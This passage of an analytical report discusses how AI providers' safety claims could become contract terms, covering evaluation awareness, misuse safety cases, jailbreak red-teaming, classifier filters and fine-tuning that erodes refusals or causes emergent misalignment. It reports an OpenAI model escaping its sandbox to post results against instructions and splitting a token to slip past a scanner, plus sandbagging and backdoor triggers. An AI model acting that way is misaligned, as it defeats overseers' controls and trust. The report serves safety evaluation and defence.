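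A little arithmetic shows how much this can matter. If a model suspects a test in a share *a* of runs, then

rate in the test = *a* × (rate when it suspects) + (1 − *a*) × (rate when it does not).

Suppose, for illustration, that a model suspects a test in 90 percent of runs and never misbehaves in those. A measured misbehaviour rate of 0.3 percent would then mean a rate of 3 percent in the other runs, which most resemble real use. Likewise, if 300 runs were all clean, only 30 would be informative, and 30 clean runs rule out only rates above about 10 percent. A model may also suspect a test without saying so in its reasoning.

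A model that concludes that nothing around it is real may do things it would not do to real people, which can push the rate up. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of its runs that its tools' results were fabricated, so its 32 percent rate may overstate what it would do on the real internet. But models also mistake real settings for simulations, as Mythos 5 did. OpenAI found models reasoning that they were in a simulation in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic. At that rate, the refund agent would mistake about 15 of its 2,000 monthly requests for simulations. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are simulated, which seems to me a good rule for evaluators.

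### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a similar case. During limited internal use, a model built to work alone for very long periods showed failures that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured.

In one case, OpenAI staff asked the model to work on a public contest for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. They told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The contest's instructions said to post results on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. Its sandbox, a closed environment meant to block outside access, prevented it from posting there, so the model spent an hour looking for a vulnerability, found one and posted the result. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cite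 it.

Earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up. Testers would have recorded that those models stayed inside the sandbox, and might have mistaken what was mostly a lack of persistence for obedience. The refund agent can face a similar conflict between instructions when a delivery note contradicts the shop's policy. In OpenAI's case, nobody had planted the conflicting instructions, which came from an ordinary document describing the contest.

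In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, which works like a password. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while the program ran, so that the scanner never detected the whole token. A control that checks actions one at a time could accept each step.

OpenAI paused internal access because of incidents like these. It turned the failures into adversarial evaluations, and found that improving the model's results on them also led to safer behaviour in use. Its models had been getting worse at remembering instructions over long runs, so it trained them specifically to remember. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing.

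Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier failures with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. Several weeks after access resumed, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention. In its account, OpenAI is candid about what went wrong but doesn't give the number of sessions, the failure rate or the detection rate, so an integrator can copy the procedure but has no figure to put into a contract.

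### Writing the missing assumptions into a contract

In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should validate an agent's whole course of action in its setting, because failures often come from interactions among planning, memory, tools and people. Of the 262 papers they reviewed, 105 dealt mainly with behaviour and only 14 with whether evidence stays valid over time. One person screened the papers, and the counts measure the amount of research, not its quality. Still, integrators most need help with whether evidence stays valid, since the refund agent's model, instructions and workload will all change after launch.

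A provider's module is still useful despite this argument. Mirto and colleagues say that component tests remain necessary, and they want contracts that state the limits of an agent's autonomy. The provider can test the model under stated conditions, and the shop can test the finished agent. A behavioural contract between them might look like this, again with invented numbers.

| Entry | What the provider writes | Reason for including it |
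|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | When the permitted route fails, the model stops and reports back; it goes outside its listed permissions in fewer than 1% of sessions | "Stays within instructions" is too vague to test |
| Assumption: length | At most 50 steps, with the original instructions in view throughout | OpenAI's models forgot instructions over long runs |
| Assumption: tools | Order lookup, refunds and e-mail to the buyer; no web access | GPT-5.5's clean record depended partly on obstacles |
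| Assumption: setting | Requests resemble the past requests used in the tests; prohibitions are written out | Mythos 5 responded to a prohibition much more than to facts |
| Confidence | No breach in 300 independent sessions in which the model's reasoning showed no suspicion of a test or simulation | Suspicion can push the measured rate either way |
| Validity conditions | This model version, without further training; same instructions and tools | Rates differed widely between models from one company |
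| Notice | Provider tells the shop within a day of any breach under these conditions, including in its own internal use | OpenAI saw its failures in internal use |

The contractor can make several of these assumptions true by capping the number of steps, fixing the list of tools and reinserting the instructions after every summary. Its enforcement claims then support the provider's behavioural claim.

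The confidence entry is the hardest to check. AISI had access to the models' full reasoning, which most customers don't get, so the shop would have to rely on an outside evaluator. The check could also be expensive, because if the model suspects a test in 80 percent of sessions, the provider has to run 1,500 to get 300 in which it doesn't. Those 300 may also be unrepresentative, for instance if they came from the easiest tasks.

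### Could broader testing or better training make the claim portable?

A provider could reply, with some justification, that these failures came from narrow tests and one badly trained model. AISI used 100 scenarios based on a single incident to compare eight models, and Anthropic has run simulations to look for harmful agent behaviour in models from six developers. OpenAI's experience suggests that tests based on real failures lead to improvements in real use.

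Tests based on incidents, however, can be written only after the incidents happen, and OpenAI says that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour. This limits how general a claim can be. In April, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had no unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk. Redwood Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, has discussed this conclusion. It is hard to see how any list of tests could establish it, because it covers tendencies that nobody has thought to test for. Broader testing is valuable because it extends the conditions under which a narrower claim holds, but the contract still has to list those conditions.

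There is a stronger case that better training partly explains the fall from 60 percent for Mythos 5 to 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1. In separate tests, UK AISI found that every model sometimes tried to cheat on cyber evaluations, but that more capable models did not cheat more often. It concluded that training methods substantially shape this behaviour, which would mean developers can reduce it. Recognising the test may explain much of the fall, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

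But a low rate may not be portable. Training could cut breaches to one in 1,000 short sessions and still leave them at one in 20 when the agent works all night with a web browser. To support a portable claim, the provider would need to vary the task length, the tools and the realism of the setting, and publish the rate for each combination. If the rate barely changed, an integrator could reasonably rely on it for a similar product the provider had never tested. If it rose with task length, the shop would at least know where to set the contractor's cap.

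## The misuse safety case: stating how well safeguards work

In both of the 2026 cases, a model misbehaved without anyone asking it to. In misuse, a person wants something harmful and the model can provide it. Once OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyberattacks, its safety case had to rest on safeguards instead of the model's inability. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also distinguishes safety cases based on inability from those based on controls.

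*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through an argument of the second kind for an imaginary developer. The developer's assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm, and the developer wants to show that the risk stays below a threshold. The argument depends on uplift, which here means how much more harm is expected if the developer releases the assistant than if it never does.

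### From red-team hours to expected harm

The top claim is that the assistant does not raise a given class of risk above a threshold T, which could be a number of deaths or a financial loss per year. Experts must first establish that the assistant could push the risk above T only through novices following one particular pathway. The developer then argues that its safeguards and procedures keep the risk from that pathway below T, which takes most of the work, and that the safeguards will stay in place.

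The argument defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt as an effort that takes more than two weeks. These definitions exclude skilled groups and quick crimes, so an integrator should read them as validity conditions.

The imaginary developer combines refusal training, identity checks, filters on inputs and outputs, account bans, and cash rewards for reporting jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model that get round its safeguards). It also retrains its model and filters every 24 hours on newly found jailbreaks. To test these safeguards, experts write a representative set of harmful requests and a red team tries to get them answered. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). For each red-teamer, the developer plots the requests fulfilled against the hours spent evading safeguards.

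Bans need a separate test, because red-teamers who kept losing their accounts would have little time left to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds hours to their score. A second team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust that time for illegal methods that testers can't use.

The uplift model then converts hours into harm. It has seven inputs:

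| Input | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| a | Attempts per year | Expert judgement |
| D | Average damage per successful attempt | Expert judgement |
| f(t) | How long people are willing to spend on an attempt | Expert judgement |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t without the assistant | Expert judgement |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with an assistant that has no safeguards | Expert judgement and capability tests |
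| Q | Requests per week that a person makes to the unguarded assistant | Expert judgement and capability tests |
| E(r) | Time needed to get r requests past the safeguards | Red team |

The risk without the assistant, the risk with the guarded assistant, and the uplift U are

R_none = aD ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R_post = aD ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

U = R_post − R_none.

The published version of the first formula has p_pre inside the integral, which must be a slip, since p_none would otherwise have no use. The red team's result enters through one more equation:

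p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

Someone who needs r requests makes the same progress as they would with the unguarded assistant, but later, because they also spend time E(r) evading the safeguards. In this model, safeguards therefore only delay people. The model also assumes that people make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false, but say that a developer can choose the inputs so that the errors overstate the risk.

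### An illustrative calculation

This example uses invented numbers to keep the arithmetic easy to check. Ten people a year attempt an attack, and each success does $100 million of damage. Half of them give up after 4 weeks, 40 percent after 12 weeks and 10 percent after 22 weeks. Without the assistant, the chance of success is zero for two weeks and then rises by 0.1 percentage points a week. With an unguarded assistant, it rises by 1 percentage point a week. People work 40 hours a week and make ten requests in a normal week's work.

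| Situation | Success after 4 / 12 / 22 weeks | Average | Expected damage per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.2% / 1% / 2% | 0.7% | $7 million | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 2% / 10% / 20% | 7% | $70 million | $63 million |
| Each request takes 4 hours to get past the safeguards | 0.2% / 4% / 9% | 2.6% | $26 million | $19 million |
| One 40-hour search finds a method that works for every request | 1% / 9% / 19% | 6% | $60 million | $53 million |

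In the third row, ten requests take 40 hours of evasion, so a week's progress takes two weeks. Someone with 12 weeks gets as far as they would have in 6 weeks with the unguarded assistant. Someone with 4 weeks would fail that way and does better working without the assistant, so the entry is 0.2 percent rather than zero. The published equations don't allow for that option, so under them very strong safeguards would seem to leave people worse off than if the assistant did not exist.

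The last row is the most important for anyone writing a contract. If the attacker spends the forty hours only once, that effort removes only about a sixth of the uplift. This happens when the attacker finds a universal jailbreak, a method that works across most requests in a subject. A figure for effort therefore means little unless the provider also states whether attackers must repeat the effort for every request, and how long a method keeps working after somebody finds it.

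### Keeping the estimate current

Safeguards can weaken after release, because many more people start looking for ways around them and may share what they find. Clymer and colleagues therefore give their developer three policies. The developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below T. It keeps the red team working throughout deployment, with permission to search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets. If the risk is forecast to exceed T, it strengthens the safeguards or restricts access within a month.

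The paper checks whether the one-month limit is short enough by simulating the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With the paper's example settings, risk takes three months to pass the threshold, because people who are partway through an attempt still have weeks of work left. The paper calls the limit arbitrary and says the right figure depends on the threat.

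They leave fast threats as an open problem. That exception has grown since 2025, because GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed less than a day to take over AISI's hardened test network. An attacker with a working jailbreak for that kind of task could finish it many times within a one-month deadline. The argument works much better for slow projects with many steps, such as some routes to a biological weapon, than for hacking.

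Clymer and colleagues give two arguments that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. The first is that language models can't fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. OpenAI's finding that Astra could underperform undetected has since weakened this argument. The second, that a model is unlikely to have hidden goals that helping novices would serve, still seems reasonable to me.

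### The trouble with "blocks 99% of harmful requests"

A filter vendor would find it much easier to promise a block rate than to estimate uplift. But the rate depends on which requests the vendor counts. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives five rates for one set of filters:

| Requests used in the test | Blocked |
|---|---|
| First public set of biology questions | 64.6% |
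| Second public set, on virology | 72.3% |
| Attacks from an earlier bug bounty that had drawn out detailed answers | 98.3% |
| Harmful questions rewritten using known jailbreak methods | 99.7% |
| Requests from an internal trial on planning an attack | 100% |

All five can be accurate at once. The most dangerous questions were deliberately left out of the public sets, so Anthropic did not expect its filters to block everything in them. A vendor could advertise 99 percent by choosing a test that produces that figure.

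Attackers can also try again, so a small chance of success per attempt adds up over many attempts. They learn from refusals too, and a single success may let them get answers on a whole subject. The block rate doesn't measure how useful the answers they got were, or how many innocent requests the filter stopped.

Block rates help a provider compare two models on the same test. Astra refused much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's cyber tests, which is evidence of real improvement. But an integrator can't learn from the refusal rate how long it would take to find a request that still works, or what someone could do with the answer. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the AI Security Institute asks which measurements of a safeguard should count and what threshold on each would correspond to a given level of risk, and a block rate alone doesn't settle either question.

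### Terms an integrator could use

In 2025, AISI set out a five-step process in AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. The developer

1. states what the safeguards have to achieve, against whom and on what assumptions;
2. lists the safeguards it plans to use;
3. documents evidence that they work, with outsiders either gathering or reviewing some of it;
4. plans regular reassessment;
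5. decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim.

The second step sorts safeguards into three groups. System safeguards stop people with access from getting harmful output, access safeguards stop would-be misusers from gaining access, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time. The groups are useful for contracts because each needs a different kind of cooperation from the integrator. The table sets out three possible promises, with invented figures.

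| Term | What the provider promises | What the scaffold must guarantee | What the deployment must guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort to evade | Skilled testers need at least 40 hours to find a method that works on most of a named set of requests | All text passes through the filter; output stops as soon as the filter flags it; nobody trains the model further | Users get no more access to the model or its safeguards than the testers had |
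| Time to find and fix | The provider detects a working method within 7 days and blocks it within 10 more | New filter versions go live at once; logs link each request to a user | Staff report suspected misuse and suspend accounts when asked |
| Expected harm | The assistant adds less than a stated amount of expected damage per year | No new tools that shorten the attacker's work, plus everything above | Identity checks; the number and type of users stay within the estimate |

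Effort is the easiest of these to measure. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that AISI's testers needed about 10 minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. Davies calls this a rough metric, and it varies widely within a single product. One model took about 5 hours to break on biological misuse but about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects, because the company had focused on biology. The promise therefore has to name the subject it covers. Davies also found that more capable models were only slightly harder to break and that most of the progress came from deliberate investment, so an integrator shouldn't assume that an upgrade brings stronger safeguards.

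An effort figure holds only if attackers cannot bypass the filter, and the software around the filter can let them do so. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a report from an early test of Anthropic's filters that looked like a universal jailbreak. The filter had correctly flagged the text, but an error in the surrounding software let participants receive up to 128 more tokens. In the refund agent, that software would be the contractor's, so a vendor who tested only the filter would miss such a fault.

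New tools can also change the figure. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which could use a terminal, it added safeguards for terminal access and for the larger number of users. An integrator who gives a chat model a terminal will probably need new measurements. The requirement not to train the model exists because further training can remove its refusals.

The time it takes to find and fix a weakness depends heavily on logs and accounts. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, which works only if OpenAI can tell users apart. If the shop sends every customer's messages through one account, a malicious customer either is hidden among thousands of honest ones or gets the whole shop flagged. The shop would have to pass on an identifier for each customer. It would also have to accept filter updates as they arrive, but integrators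 usually want to freeze the version they tested.

Expected harm is the closest to what a regulator or insurer wants to know, but it requires the most from everyone else. The estimate covers every integrator's users, while each integrator controls only its own. I think expected harm works better as the provider's internal target than as a contract term, with the provider passing the first two terms down to integrators.

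### Anthropic's filters and the ASL-3 report

Anthropic requires AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 the company applied them to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without having determined that the model had this capability. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the protections included filters that at first covered only biological weapons.

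Anthropic calls these filters Constitutional Classifiers. Developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content in ordinary language. A language model uses the list to generate many example requests and answers, which the developers translate, paraphrase and rewrite in the style of known jailbreaks. They train one classifier on inputs and another on outputs. The output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it, so it can stop an answer partway through. If a new danger appears, the developers can add it to the list and generate new training data.

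Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the research paper, reports these results:

- In a private test, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.
- In an automated test of a later version, 10,000 jailbreak prompts succeeded 4.4 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent without the filters.
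- That version refused 0.38 percentage points more of the real traffic and used 23.7 percent more computing power.
- In a week-long public challenge, participants spent about 3,700 hours. Four people got answers to all eight forbidden questions, one of them with a method that Anthropic counted as universal.

The ASL-3 report says that the four needed at least 33 hours each and 50 on average. In the illustrative calculation, a one-off effort of 40 hours barely reduced uplift, so these times would be worrying on their own. Anthropic relies on two further arguments.

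The first is that a jailbreak makes the answers worse. Anthropic asked 24 people without biology experience to plan how to obtain a dangerous virus. One group had only internet search, another had a model without safeguards, and a third had the model with safeguards plus a jailbreak developed by an expert. The jailbreak group did not do statistically significantly better than the search-only group, while the group using the model without safeguards did clearly better than both. With eight people per group, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit, and Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks would help as little.

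The second argument is that the company can repair its safeguards quickly. In an experiment, it generated variations on known attacks, retrained the filter on them and cut the success rate of later attacks from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. Training the new filter took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though deploying it can take days. The retrained filter also flagged more harmless material on some test sets, with false positives rising from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. Anthropic says that many fixes take 1 to 10 days, but that a fundamental weakness could take weeks or months to fix.

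From this, Anthropic estimates that a highly effective public jailbreak will be available on one day in every 5 to 10, or less often. This is close to a usable contract term, but an average doesn't show how those days are distributed. Someone who needs ten answers a week could also save up the questions for a day when the jailbreak works. Anthropic replies, in effect, that novices need to ask, try something and ask again over a long period. Clymer and colleagues make a similar assumption, that a person gains little from extra requests on any one day. Evidence from trials would strengthen both arguments. A contract should also state the longest gap in protection as well as the average.

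Judged against AISI's five steps, the report does well on evidence and reassessment. Anthropic says it will investigate and correct any material change within 30 days, and review its safeguards before putting a model into a new kind of product. The report is weaker on the first step, because it defines success as putting "significant obstacles" in the most likely paths to harm, a standard that is hard to fail. Also, according to the report, most of the red-teaming was on earlier filters, and the filters in production are smaller and tuned to refuse less.

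Anthropic's standard requires it to document how its protections work when a partner company hosts the model, but the company keeps that documentation confidential, so integrators can't consult it. Vetted customers can get exemptions from the filters. A firm that builds on an exempt account can't use the published figures, because the safeguard they describe is partly switched off for that account.

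### Figures from 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes a system that uses less compute than the earlier one and appears to be stronger. The paper reports that the two earlier filters could miss harmful exchanges in which the request and the answer each looked harmless alone, so the new system replaces them with one classifier that reads both together. In the final version, a probe screens traffic first and passes about 5.5 percent of it to this classifier. The probe takes little compute because it is a simple calculation on numbers that the model already produces while writing its answer.

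| System | High-risk weaknesses found | Computing cost (earlier filters = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair of filters | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for requests and answers together | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a larger classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

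A high-risk weakness is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk weakness, which took 30 hours to find, and no method that got the model to answer all eight questions.

Anthropic puts the extra compute at about 1 percent, down from 23.7 percent. The refusal rate is 0.05 percent, which is 87 percent lower than the 0.38 percent of the first published version. At that rate, a shop with 2,000 requests a month would have about one refused, and probably fewer, because refund e-mails rarely mention viruses.

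The gain in security is less certain. Even if the attempts were independent, one discovery in 198,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.028 per thousand, which is higher than the earlier filters' measured rate of 0.019. The final system may well be more secure, but this test alone doesn't establish that. The tests also differed in which model the filters protected and how participants were rewarded.

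The probe and a separate classifier share fewer mistakes than two separate classifiers do, so pairing them provides more redundancy. The probe also takes the least compute of the safeguards, but it is the hardest to separate from the model's own module because it reads the internal workings of one particular model. An outside vendor normally can't supply a probe for a rented model, and an integrator that switches models can't take the probe along.

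Anthropic's later products separate the model from its safeguards more cleanly. In September 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 with fewer restrictions, so an integrator can see which part of the safety argument belongs to the filters. In the previous generation, Fable 5 switched to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 to answer flagged cyber requests, and Anthropic found that it therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. This is a good design because flagged requests go to a model with known limits, but the safety claim still depends on the filter flagging the requests it should.

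Strict safeguards also made Fable 5 less useful to legitimate users. Anthropic said at launch that it had deliberately made the safeguards stricter than ideal. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an update had cut the switches to a weaker model on biology questions by about 85 percent. Fewer switches are good for users, but an integrator who relied on the old filter's test results would need to know whether Anthropic had also tested the new one against attackers. The cyber filters block some legitimate work too, including, according to IT Brief New Zealand, penetration testing, in which a company pays people to attack its own systems.

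If a contract obliges the provider to notify customers of a breach, the two sides also need to agree in advance on what counts as one. Shortly after Fable 5 launched, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model, and Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks, which could be used to define a breach if other companies adopted it.

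### Whether red-teamers resemble attackers

Paid testers might be less determined or less skilled than real criminals. Clymer and colleagues try to make the test err toward overstating the risk. The developer in their safety case hires people with a record of evading safeguards, pays them for success, drops the weak performers and excludes anyone with shares in the company. The testers can also pick the easiest requests first, which a real attacker following a plan can't do.

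Anthropic's public challenge was easier than real misuse would be in two further ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a novice would find out only by trying to use it. The company also left the filters unchanged all week, when normally it would have fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

These are good replies about the typical attacker. But the safety case requires only that red-teamers be more competent than novices on average, and novices can copy a jailbreak that one expert has published. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's two-stage system, though not for the final system, and UK AISI has found them in every system it has tested. The important quantities are therefore how quickly the fastest person in the world finds a method and how soon afterwards the provider learns of it.

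For this reason, Anthropic treats a public jailbreak as its main threat and pays up to $26,000 for a report. For 50 hours of work, that is up to $520 an hour. Whether this is enough depends on what a criminal would pay, so both Anthropic and the hypothetical developer monitor the black market.

### Estimates that rest on judgement

Six of the model's seven inputs rest at least partly on expert opinion. Anthropic declined to produce such an estimate, saying that nobody can ground the risk "in solid real-world statistics" or make confident statements about expected damage. Clymer and colleagues accept that theirs is a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They also warn that overly cautious inputs could raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

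Separating the inputs narrows the disagreement. The number of attempts and the damage per success are the hardest to know, but the result is proportional to both. In the illustrative calculation, safeguards that add 4 hours to each request leave 30 percent of the original uplift ($19 million out of $63 million), and that share would be the same with 1,000 attempts a year or ten times the damage. A provider can therefore compare two safeguards without knowing either number.

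The share still depends on how long people persist and how much the assistant helps them, but developers can at least study the assistant's effect with trials like Anthropic's. The absolute figure also depends on the number of attempts. Since the top claim compares expected harm with the threshold T, a tenfold error in that number could lead developers to misjudge whether a product falls below it. I would rely on the model for ranking safeguards and finding weak assumptions, but not for certifying that the risk is below T.

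### Harmless requests spread over several models

A patient attacker could break a project into questions that each look innocent and put them to different companies' models. The uplift model assumes that people make the same requests they would make to an unguarded assistant, so it doesn't represent this strategy directly. But the red team may rephrase requests, split them up and use other AI models, so a good test would include some of it. Anthropic considers the route unlikely because it designed its filters to catch harmful projects behind benign questions, though this is more a statement of intent than evidence that the filters work. OpenAI has made its safeguards better at connecting separate conversations, which should help against someone who uses only OpenAI's models.

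Uplift becomes difficult to attribute when there are several providers. Suppose that a novice's chance of success is 1 percent without AI, 2 percent with either of two models and 8 percent with both. Each company, testing only its own model, finds an uplift of one percentage point, but the two models together add seven. A company that includes its rival's model in the baseline finds an uplift of six points. Anthropic avoids some of this problem by measuring harm against the tools that attackers had in 2023, so it can't excuse its own contribution by pointing to a competitor's.

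Some products send each question to whichever company's model is cheapest or best at that kind of task. Each provider sees only the requests sent to its own models, so only the integrator that built the product can keep the logs that would reveal a pattern of misuse across providers.

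## Fine-tuning after release: how customization invalidates a model's safety claims

The provider's promises to the refund shop all depend on nobody training the model further. Integrators often have good reasons to train it anyway. The shop might want an agent that writes in the shop's tone and knows the refund policy without pages of instructions. A common way to get one is fine-tuning, which means continuing a released model's training on new examples. The shop could use a few thousand of last year's refund e-mails and its staff's replies.

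Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. The provider's test results describe the original weights, and nobody can yet reliably tell from the new weights which results still hold. Someone therefore has to rerun the tests, but for most customized models it is unclear who should do so.

### Harmless data and weaker refusals

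Researchers have known about this problem since the first commercial fine-tuning services. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, studied GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI's customers could fine-tune through a paid service, and Llama-2, whose weights Meta had published. They wrote 330 harmful requests in 11 categories that the companies' usage policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the "harmfulness rate" is the share of answers that scored 5.

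Deliberately fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than 20 cents and raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8 to 88.8 percent. An honest integrator should worry more about the results with harmless training data. That data included Alpaca and Dolly, which are public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains similar material about images.

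| Training data | Model | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Alpaca | Llama-2 | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Dolly | Llama-2 | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | Llama-2 | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset has its own system prompt, which Qi and colleagues kept the same before and after fine-tuning. They offer two explanations for why fine-tuning makes the model less safe. The model may partly forget its safety training while it learns something else, or training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. Their experiments don't distinguish between the two.

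The damage was greater for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other categories, in both models and with every harmless dataset. Fraud is the category closest to the shop's business, and an average over all 11 categories would partly hide the damage there. More aggressive training settings generally did more damage, and an integrator could easily choose them without knowing this.

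Both models are long obsolete, so these percentages are not a reliable guide to models released in 2026. But the study shows how a well-meaning team could multiply its model's rate of harmful answers nearly sixfold without noticing. The team's own test results would probably improve, because the model had become better at the task the team was measuring.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection to the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws without telling the user. When asked about other subjects, the fine-tuned model sometimes gave malicious advice or asserted that AI should enslave humans. About 20 percent of its answers to eight questions were misaligned, compared with practically none of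 the original GPT-4o's. Because the researchers selected the questions, the 20 percent is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

Control models trained on secure code did not change in this way. A model trained to comply with harmful requests accepted more of them, but showed much less of the broad misalignment. In another control, the training examples contained the same flawed code, but the user asked for it for a computer security class, and the broad misalignment did not appear. So flawed code by itself doesn't seem to be the cause. A plausible explanation is that the original examples taught the model to be an assistant that quietly harms the person it is helping, and that this carried over to other subjects.

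Later work makes the security-class control less reassuring. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained on the classroom version of the data still wrote insecure code about as often as those trained on the original data. When the standing instructions included one sentence about teaching a cybersecurity class, these models became broadly misaligned a small fraction of the time. The model they started from showed no misalignment with the same sentence. The classroom framing had apparently limited the misalignment to a particular context rather than preventing it.

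*Conditional misalignment* (2026) says that the usual remedies for emergent misalignment can hide it behind contextual triggers. One remedy is to mix examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour into the insecure-code training data. To check whether this hides misalignment, the paper tests GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both in ordinary conversation and in settings that resemble coding, such as an unrelated question placed inside a web application template. Anyone who tests a customized model only with ordinary chat questions may therefore be testing it where misalignment is least likely to appear.

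Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for an explanation inside the model by comparing its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, before and after narrow fine-tuning. The shift in activations on the training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with the shift on the evaluation questions. This suggests that the training moved the model in a direction that many subjects share, instead of adding a separate habit for one task. They also varied the learning schedule to look for a model that had learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere, but found no strong example.

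Zhang and colleagues found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict which evaluation questions it would score badly on afterwards. A provider might use these predictions to decide where to test a customer's model most heavily, but it is too early to use them in place of the tests.

The shop's data could contain something similar to the insecure code. Suppose some employees, under pressure to meet a target last year, falsely told customers they had missed the refund deadline. In those replies, the employee quietly works against the customer asking for help, within a narrow subject. It is uncertain whether training on a few hundred such replies would make a current model dishonest more generally. The shop should remove them regardless, but finding them will take some work because they are polite and a filter for offensive language would pass them all.

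### Fine-tuning services and open weights

If the shop uses a provider's fine-tuning service, it uploads its examples, and the provider trains and hosts the new model. The provider can screen the examples, add safety data, test the model before releasing it to the shop, and withdraw it later. Qi and colleagues tried the first three measures in 2023, and each gave only partial protection.

- OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged only 17 of 100 explicitly harmful training requests. GPT-4 flagged all 100, so better screening was possible. But none of the screening tools, GPT-4 included, flagged a set of ten innocuous-looking examples that also removed most refusals. Screening is no help with a collection like Alpaca, where there is nothing to flag.
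- Mixing 500 safety examples into Alpaca reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8 to 19.7 percent, which was still more than three times the original 5.5 percent. Using 1,000 safety examples did no better.
- A dishonest customer can defeat a test after training. One fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 4.2 percent of the ordinary test requests, and to 63.3 percent when the request contained a hidden trigger.

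Although the shop has no reason to plant a trigger in its own agent, it could end up with one by accident if the context of a refund e-mail sets off behaviour that the provider's general test does not elicit.

Screening also reduces the privacy of the shop's customers, because the provider has to inspect e-mails that contain their names and addresses. The shop should remove these details first, which also prevents the model from memorizing them.

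When a developer releases a model with open weights, anyone can download the weights, change them and run the result on their own computers. The developer cannot screen the fine-tuning data or test the modified model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds that developers have no common standard for deciding when or how to release weights, which nobody can recall once they are published. It proposes tiers of release, in which a rigorous risk assessment determines how open a model should be.

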